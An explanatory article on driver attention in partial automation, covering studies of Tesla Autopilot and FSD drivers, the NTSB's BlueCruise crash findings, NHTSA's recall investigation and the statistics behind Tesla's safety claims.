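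For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each got about 90 minutes of training, then used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, the central screen silently showed a small gray icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver usually had about 15 seconds to respond before the first beep. After further beeps, Autopilot sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel or rolling a dial on it ended the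 sequence.

The drivers soon learned how this worked. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often warnings occurred per 1,000 miles on Autopilot.

| Week | Silent warnings only | Warnings that went further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, drivers were triggering 26 percent more silent warnings, but 64 percent fewer warnings escalated. Drivers had learned to let go of the wheel, wait for the blue light, nudge the wheel and let go again. In the seconds around silent warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares of time spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also let go again about a second sooner after a warning ended. In 126 cases, they moved the wheel with a knee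 or another body part instead of a hand.

This differs a little from ordinary complacency. The drivers remembered that they were supposed to supervise the car, and they were getting better at passing its test for supervision, but the test was a poor measure of whether they were watching the road. The silent warning even drew their eyes away from the road, mostly to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before the warning and 56 percent of the time during it.

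The drivers were less inattentive than the number of warnings suggests. In about half the cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The researchers analyzed only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they did not measure attention over whole trips. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

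It is also unclear whether the new habit was more dangerous. These drivers were replacing a few long lapses with many short ones, and each long lapse carries more risk than a short one. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, but that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

### Evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert

Tesla's best evidence comes from a different MIT project, which recorded Model S and Model X owners in their own cars. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they still noticed and handled situations that required them to act.

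The cars covered 323,384 miles, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot. Drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of that distance, or about 112,000 miles, roughly nine times as many as in the study of new drivers. The researchers reviewed the 18,928 times Autopilot was switched off and looked for "tricky situations", in which something about the road or the system made it difficult to continue.

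They found about 8,700 cases. Rei reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of them and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent were labeled "other." Drivers did not respond slowly or miss the problem in any of the cases.

This is serious evidence against the claim that Autopilot drivers generally stop supervising. If they had stopped, they should have reacted late in at least a few of those thousands of situations. The drivers were also ordinary owners on ordinary trips, not people in a simulator.

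Still, the researchers started from occasions when Autopilot switched off, which leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed. If a driver is reading a message while the car drifts over a lane line and then corrects itself, Autopilot stays on and the researchers have nothing to review. To measure how often drivers miss mistakes, they would have to identify mistakes whether or not the driver responded. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* concluded that the study, which Musk had promoted, fell well short of proving the safety concerns unfounded.

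The study also covers too few situations to rule out rare lapses. By the rule of three, a clean record in 8,700 tricky situations is compatible with drivers missing as many as 1 in 2,900. These situations came up about every nine miles on Autopilot, so at that rate a driver would miss one about every 26,000 miles. Most such misses would be harmless, but some could cause a crash.

### Longer glances away from the road

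Two years later, other MIT researchers used recordings from the same project, which Fridman had previously led, according to Electrek. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined where drivers looked before and after 290 non-emergency occasions when they switched Autopilot off on the highway.

Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on. They most often looked down or at the center of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of those glances lasted more than two seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers 176 feet in two seconds. The drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances away.

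A related paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, examined whether this happens because automation has been on for a while. Among 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic, the change came immediately after they switched Autopilot on. They looked down and at the center screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. So attention can drop at once rather than fade slowly during a trip, but these drivers owned their cars and may have formed the habit over earlier trips.

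Drivers do not always look away more with automation on. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando and Victor found that automation made very little difference to how drivers alternate between looking at the road and looking at something else. In routine driving, people looked at the road ahead about 80 percent of the time whether they were driving manually or not. The effect of automation probably depends on which system drivers have and which roads they use it on.

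### How both MIT studies can be right

Fridman and colleagues looked at difficult moments, while Morando and colleagues looked at uneventful ones. A driver who checks a phone on a straight, empty stretch but looks up well before a construction zone would have more long glances away from the road in Morando's study and a perfect record in Fridman's.

This is a sensible way to divide attention when drivers can see trouble coming, but it doesn't help when the car makes a mistake on an easy road. Suppose a driver looks away 20 percent of the time, but never near a visible hazard such as a construction zone. If the system fails at random on quiet stretches, the driver will be looking away during about one failure in five.

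Drivers of early versions of Autopilot may also have stayed alert because the system needed help so often. A tricky situation every nine miles regularly reminded them that the car could not drive without help. The 2019 study's result may not apply to a later version that needs help once in several hundred miles. The study could not test this because it didn't compare systems that differed greatly in reliability.

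### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

All of these studies assume that a driver who is watching the road will act when necessary. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for half an hour, driving itself very reliably. The lead car then swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car in the lane ahead.

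In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked for them automatically.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. The researchers had told them that they were responsible for supervising the car and explained what it could not do. The car also reminded them when they looked away too much, which kept most drivers' eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

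More detailed instructions made little difference. Five of the 16 people who had read a short manual crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who had taken half an hour of training, which included a video about the car failing to detect an obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed.

One driver who hit the garbage bag had been about to steer but didn't because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". That explanation was typical. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the earlier recordings to compare drivers who reported high and low trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. Four drivers reported trust between those levels, and none of them crashed.

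| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds before the obstacle | 7.3 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Began to steer | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

The times are medians. Both groups noticed that something was wrong at about the same time, but the trusting drivers waited longer to respond, and some never did. Those who crashed had been paying enough attention at that moment, but 95 percent of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

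Attention earlier in the drive still mattered. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the previous half hour, so they may have had a weaker sense of what the car was responding to. Because drivers rated their trust after the event, some who had just hit a garbage bag may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they had done nothing.

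The setting probably also encouraged people to wait. There was no other traffic, staff were sitting in the back, and people don't expect a carmaker to let its own employees get hurt. The 28 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often this would happen on a highway. But the experiment shows that a driver can follow the usual instructions, with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and still fail to intervene in time.

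One surprise may not stop drivers from expecting the car to act. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 people who had read the manual, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

### The crashes at Williston and Mountain View

Joshua Brown died on May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, when his Model S hit the side of a truck turning left across the highway. The car was going 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and it passed under the trailer, which tore off the roof. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from data the car had stored.

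Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and once went almost six minutes without detecting them. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. He seems to have touched the wheel mainly when the car warned him, much as the 14 new drivers learned to do. He could keep his hands off the wheel for far longer than they could, because at highway speed that version of Autopilot waited between one and five minutes before its first warning.

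Brown's last recorded action, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph. He did not brake or steer. Neither did the car, because Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognize traffic crossing its path. According to Automotive Fleet, NHTSA thought he had been distracted for at least seven seconds.

Nobody knows what Brown was doing just before the crash. The truck driver told a reporter that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. The NTSB found no evidence that he had been using any of his devices, but it could not rule this out because the crash had damaged his phone and one of his laptops. The time he spent with his hands off the wheel does not show where he was looking either, since a person can watch the road without holding the wheel.

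The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stay disengaged for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. This fits both Tesla's view that Brown ignored its guidance and the human-factors view that the system made that easy. The finding does not mention Tesla's marketing.

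Walter Huang's fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 happened on a road with a more complicated layout. His Model X was on Autopilot in the carpool lane of US 101, near where a separate carpool exit for Highway 85 splits off to the left, according to The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot danger from “passive vigilance” effect* (2020). In November 2020 Ian Reagan, who led the Volvo studies at IIHS, said investigators had identified driver inattention as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation he had seen. The problem extends beyond Tesla, since Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) also point to fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise.

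### Why crashes cannot show how common inattention is

Reagan's observation doesn't prove that inattention is widespread, because investigators only see the trips that ended in a crash. If a driver looks up in time, there is no crash and no report. Inattention could be a factor in every fatal crash and still be rare among drivers, or it could be common, with most inattentive drivers never crashing.

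Crash reports also can't show how much more dangerous inattention makes a trip, unless we know how common it is on other trips. If *c* is the share of crashes in which the driver was inattentive, and *d* is the share of all driving with the system on that is inattentive, then:

relative risk = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*d* / (1 − *d*)]

Crash reports alone cannot show how much inattention raises the risk of a crash. If 90 percent of crashes involve an inattentive driver, and drivers are inattentive for half of their miles with the system on, then inattention makes a crash nine times as likely per mile. If they are inattentive for 90 percent of those miles, it makes no difference.

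The NTSB recognized part of this problem in its Williston investigation, where one of the safety issues it examined was the lack of "exposure data", or records of how much people use these systems and under what conditions. The month-long studies supply some of this data, but a few dozen volunteers are not enough to give a reliable value of *d* for the millions of people who drive such cars.

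## Whether reminders and cameras keep drivers attentive

Cars with partial automation check whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they aren't, but these checks have a poor record so far. Investigators have found many crashes in which drivers passed the checks while hardly watching the road, and there is no public evidence that Tesla's 2023 recall of about 2 million cars solved the problem. Checks that worked well would largely answer the human-factors researchers' concerns, because a driver who stopped watching would get a warning within seconds.

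### What a car can measure

A car cannot measure attention directly, so it measures behavior that usually accompanies it. According to NBC Connecticut, Tesla uses torque sensors in the steering wheel to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel, and a cabin camera to follow the driver's gaze.

Drivers can easily satisfy a torque sensor without looking at the road, as the new Tesla drivers showed by learning to nudge the wheel when prompted. The sensor can also miss a hand that is only resting on the wheel.

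A camera comes closer to measuring whether the driver is paying attention. The NTSB describes Ford's camera system in its report on the San Antonio crash and a second crash in Philadelphia. The camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen, the instrument panel, a side window or the footwell. Only the windshield counts as watching the road. The warnings begin when the driver looks anywhere else for more than 5 seconds straight.

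The first warning is usually a message on the instrument panel with a chime. A driver who is already looking at the panel gets the message first and the chime 3 seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car travels almost 550 feet in the 5 seconds before the first warning.

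Ford's camera system checks only for distraction, not for drowsiness or intoxication. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from changes in how the driver steers, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly would miss some inattentive drivers. Mary Cummings, who testified against Tesla in the Miami case, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face forward with eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". The Volvo test-track experiment supports this, since 21 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Better monitoring can reduce the danger from drivers who look away, but it probably helps much less with drivers who watch the road and wait for the car to act.

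### How NHTSA investigated Autopilot

NHTSA opened an investigation on August 13, 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped in or beside the road, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). It expanded the investigation in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

The agency set aside 489 of these, mostly because another driver was at fault, there was too little evidence, or Autopilot had not been fully on. Of the 489, 75 involved FSD Beta. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car left the road after losing traction on a wet or slippery surface. In the other 111, the driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without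 realizing it, and the car ran off the road with the cruise control still on.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the head-on group, and they killed 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of this group's crashes. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten, and less than two seconds in only eight.

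In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could tell what the driver did, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked in the last second. One of the fatal crashes closely resembled Joshua Brown's. In July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

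These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, so the warnings were not catching their inattention. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that could do a lot and was easy to turn on. It said this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency also criticized the name, noting that other carmakers tended to use words like "assist" and "team".

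NHTSA looked only at crashes, so it could not determine how often Tesla's monitoring failed. Distracted people driving without assistance also hit things they had been able to see for five seconds, and NHTSA did not say how often unassisted drivers do this. The crashes still showed that a driver could satisfy Tesla's checks without watching the road.

### What Tesla changed in the recall

On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. Tesla wrote in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". That is hard to reconcile with its argument in court that a driver who looks away is solely to blame, although Tesla hedged the statement with "may".

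Tesla made the changes in software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five of them.

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who overrode the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed down noticeably instead of carrying on without steering.
- Away from highways, the car applied stricter attention checks as it approached traffic controls, such as stop signs.
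- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Tesla suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers with three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the cabin camera was available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla made the text of the warnings larger and moved it higher on the screen.

The suspension is the biggest change for someone like George McGee, who had kept using Autopilot despite 23 strikeouts in three months. Under the new rule, he would presumably have lost access to it for at least a week. The rule would have less effect on drivers who nudge the wheel on time and never strike out.

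The single-pull setting gave less protection than it seemed to, because Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road and NHTSA found that drivers could change it while driving. Owners had to find the setting in a menu, and those who didn't realize they had been switching off the automatic steering were unlikely to look for a way to prevent it.

### Crashes after the fix

NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. None involved a reported injury. They fell into the same three groups as the crashes before the update.

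| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip and left the road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering without realizing it | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions are almost identical, though the last type should have become rarer relative to the others if the single-pull setting had worked well. But 20 crashes are too few to show much. They also can't show whether crashes became less common overall, since the total depends on how far people drove with the new software.

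NHTSA engineers tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. A driver might therefore be able to avoid the new checks by taping over the camera. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

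NHTSA asked Tesla for the information that could settle the question, including how many miles cars with and without the fix drove on Autopilot each week and how many warnings drivers received. Tesla sent its first response on July 1, 2024, and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). That August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla two more weeks to answer one of its questions.

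NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. According to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99 percent, had the new software by the end of 2025. That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether the fix made drivers more attentive.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise had the kind of camera-based driver monitoring that critics wanted Tesla to rely on. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles eight days apart. The NTSB investigated both crashes and published its report in March 2026.

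| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Time | February 24, 2024, 9:48 p.m. | March 3, 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking mostly at the central screen, probably for directions | Probably using a phone |
| Alcohol and other substances | Police saw no signs in the Ford driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal standard | Alcohol had impaired the Ford driver, and cannabis may have made it worse |
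| Braking or steering before impact | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra pulled up behind it to help. Another car swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford then hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

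Neither Ford driver could count on the car to stop by itself. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking to recognize a stopped car at high speed and at night, as in these crashes. The NTSB thought that in the Philadelphia crash, the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the impact if the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph.

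The NTSB found that over-reliance contributed to both crashes. Its role is clearer in San Antonio, where the driver seems to have been sober and was following directions to a charging station. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably on the phone and 27 mph over the limit, and she might well have crashed without BlueCruise. The investigators recognized this by listing impairment first and calling her conduct "misuse" as well as over-reliance. Still, BlueCruise let her travel at that speed through a work zone without her hands on the wheel.

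It is hard to blame either crash on the name, since "BlueCruise" misled the fewest people in the British survey.

### How a quick glance reset the timer

The San Antonio car recorded where its driver was looking, so investigators could compare his behavior with the system's response. BlueCruise twice warned him to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He evidently looked up each time, which ended the warning, and then went back to the screen.

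In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. Between these glances, he looked through the windshield for no more than 0.4 seconds altogether. BlueCruise gave no warning in that time, and its software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Two weeks later, he told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The system had worked as Ford designed it. The 5-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without a warning, watching the road about 4 percent of the time. A fifth of a second is probably too short for anyone to understand a traffic situation, let alone notice that a dark shape ahead is not moving.

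The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness in Ford's system, which could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a nearer object in the same direction. Investigators tested this by having someone hold a phone upright in the driver's line of sight. They concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone this way without setting off a warning. A driver who wants to avoid warnings has a reason to put the phone there, because looking down at it would start the timer.

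In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to correct both problems in its new cars and asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. The monitoring would have to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. The NTSB also wants the warnings spaced to minimize the time drivers spend looking away.

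Adding up glances should catch a driver like the one in San Antonio. But good drivers also look away from the windshield to check a mirror or the speedometer, and a system that counts every such glance will sometimes warn people who are driving well. Drivers who get too many pointless warnings may learn to ignore them or defeat the camera. The NTSB did not test how many extra warnings its proposal would produce.

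It also repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and limit or prevent driving. Such a system would probably have helped more in Philadelphia than any change to the gaze timer.

Carmakers may not learn that their monitoring has failed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when an investigator contacted the company. Federal rules do not require cars to record what a partial automation system was doing before a crash. Announcing the findings, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the country "cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026).

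### Videos of sleeping Tesla drivers

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 posted that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the count in a letter to the transportation secretary on September 9, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*.

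If even a few of the videos are genuine, they show that someone can fall asleep in a moving Tesla despite the camera and the warnings. The videos cannot be used to work out how often this happens, because that would require the total number of trips and the number with a sleeping driver. Most sleeping drivers presumably go unfilmed, while some people may pretend to be asleep to make a popular video. With well over a million people subscribing to FSD, 17 videos could represent a handful of reckless people or a small sample of a common habit. A short clip also does not show whether the car woke the driver moments later.

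Some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses. Their accounts are consistent with NHTSA's tests of the recalled cars, although Tesla may have changed its software since then.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to messages that Tesla reportedly began showing with a 2025 software update. One read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to WIRED, as quoted in his office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). Another suggested letting FSD help after the car had drifted in its lane.

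FSD depends on a driver who can catch its mistakes, and a driver whose car has just detected signs of tiredness may not be able to. A message telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid this problem. Tesla could argue that a tired person who will keep driving anyway is better off with a car that holds its lane, but that may be true only for the next few seconds.

The messages encourage tired drivers to use FSD, but they do not show that Tesla has relaxed its monitoring. Drivers' accounts are also inconclusive. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that many say they can keep their hands off the wheel for long periods, whereas Tesla has said that both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Someone would have to test the same car before and after each update, as NHTSA did with the recall,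 to find out whether Tesla became more lenient in 2025 or 2026.

### Letting the driver steer too

Warnings are meant to regain a driver's attention after it has lapsed. Engineers can also design the car to give drivers a reason to stay involved, for example by letting the driver and the system steer together. Shared steering lets a driver move over within the lane to give a truck more room while the system keeps helping, whereas in a car without it, the same small movement turns off the lane centering.

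IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed shared steering, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. One showed an empty road. In the others, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in the most alarming one, the pickup had been weaving in and out of its lane.

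With the steady pickup, owners with shared steering were 26 percent more likely than other owners to say they would steer away, and 40 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. With the weaving pickup, they were 29 percent more likely to say they would steer away and 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off. On the empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands, so shared steering seems to matter most when there is something to react to.

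Owners in both groups tended to believe that their system kept helping while they steered, even if it actually switched off. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers whose system switched off may have learned to avoid steering because repeatedly reactivating it is a nuisance. If she is right, design can change what drivers do without changing what they believe about the car, which a new name or a longer manual would be unlikely to do.

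Hands-free design does not easily explain the result, because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But the owners had chosen their cars, and people who like to stay involved may prefer certain brands. The percentages are also relative, so a drop from 50 to 30 percent of owners and a drop from 5 to 3 percent would both count as 40 percent. Most importantly, the survey measured what people said they would do after watching a video, and drivers looking at a phone will not see the pickup.

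NHTSA's investigation gives another reason to prefer shared steering. The agency found that Autopilot resisted the driver's steering before switching off Autosteer, whereas other carmakers' systems paused and then resumed automatically. In its more detailed analysis, 43 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental override happened less than five seconds later. A system that resumed steering might have prevented some of these crashes.

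When IIHS rates partial automation, it now checks for shared steering by moving the car gently from one side of the lane to the other. The NTSB says that IIHS and Euro NCAP, a European program that rates the safety of new cars, already test driver monitoring more strictly than Ford's system required. A poor rating may embarrass a carmaker, but it does not stop the company from selling the car in the United States, where no federal standard specifies what driver monitoring must detect.

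Shared steering does not keep drivers attentive by itself either. BlueCruise allows it, but the driver in San Antonio still spent almost all of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the screen.

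## Whether supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving

Weak driver monitoring would matter less if people using FSD crashed less often anyway. Unassisted drivers also get tired, drunk and distracted. In the harm-rate formula, a system that rarely fails can make up for a driver who misses most of its failures. Tesla says that cars on FSD (Supervised) have about one-ninth as many serious crashes as the average American driver. Most of that advantage comes from comparing different kinds of crashes and cars. Compared with other Teslas, cars on FSD still have an advantage of about two and a half to one, but Tesla has not shown that FSD causes it.

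### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes how many miles its cars travel for each "major collision", which usually means a crash that set off an airbag. In November 2025 it reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles on FSD in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). By July 2026 the figure was 5.5 million miles per collision, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). The table lists it with Tesla's other figures from early 2026, taken from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

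| Kind of driving | Miles per major collision | Compared with US average |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 1 |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 1.3 times as far |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 3.3 times |
| Tesla on FSD (Supervised) | 5.5 million | 8.3 times |

Koopman explains in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the cars without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and drowsiness warnings, are Teslas built before 2014. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers by November 2026.

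Tesla calculates the US average by dividing the miles that all American vehicles travel by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car needed towing. It says the database behind this estimate is the closest match to its own count of major collisions. The main alternatives cover either only fatal crashes or all crashes reported to the police, about 72 percent of which only damage property.

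### Airbags and tow trucks

In a May investigation, Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had inflated its safety advantage about threefold by comparing its own airbag crashes with other drivers' tow-away crashes, which often don't set off airbags. The federal data Tesla used also include a count of airbag crashes. Tesla explained why it chose that database, but not why it used the tow-away total instead of the airbag count.

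An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company's cars and ordinary cars are equally safe.

| Invented figures | Company's cars | Ordinary cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that need a tow truck | 90 | 90 |
| Of these, crashes that set off an airbag | 30 | 30 |
| Crashes the company counts | 30 | 90 |
| Miles per counted crash | 3.3 million | 1.1 million |

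The company can advertise that its cars go three times as far between crashes, even though the fleets do not differ. If its cars were worse and had 45 airbag crashes, it could still claim they were twice as safe.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid Tesla's crash comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the average driver. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars on FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Benedetti got about three times, and he warned that because of other flaws, even this was not a fair measure of safety.

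Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. In November 2025, it had stopped including Autopilot miles in the FSD figure, which removed many easy highway miles. In early 2026, it dropped Autopilot from its list of active safety features. Neither change affects the airbag comparison, and Tesla's advertised advantage has since grown from seven times to nine.

### New Teslas and old cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Carmakers of all kinds have added blind-spot monitoring and automatic braking in the years between. Koopman told Reuters that "any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car".

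By Tesla's own figures, little of the headline safety advantage comes from FSD. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features already goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average. The mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes could account for nearly all of that difference.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid", and it is clearly the better one because it uses the same crash definition and sensors for both groups. In that comparison, FSD does 2.5 times as well as manual driving with active safety features. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports a similar claim by Ashok Elluswamy, who now directs Tesla's AI work. Basenor adds that cars on FSD tend to be newer than other Teslas, so age may still explain some of the difference.

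### Crashes missing from the count

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised Reuters' findings in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Besides the two mismatches, they objected to two ways Tesla's FSD total can omit crashes.

Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognize a hazard and take over, but some drivers need longer. A five-second window could have missed as many as 12 of the 55 crashes involving accidental overrides that NHTSA analyzed in its Autopilot investigation.

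A 30-second window can instead include crashes that have nothing to do with FSD, because a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time and the driver may make a mistake of their own. NHTSA chose 15 seconds for one of its current FSD inquiries. Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing its count for all three windows. The choice also affects the comparison within Tesla's fleet. A crash eight seconds after a takeover presumably counts as manual driving, which would make FSD look better and manual driving look worse.

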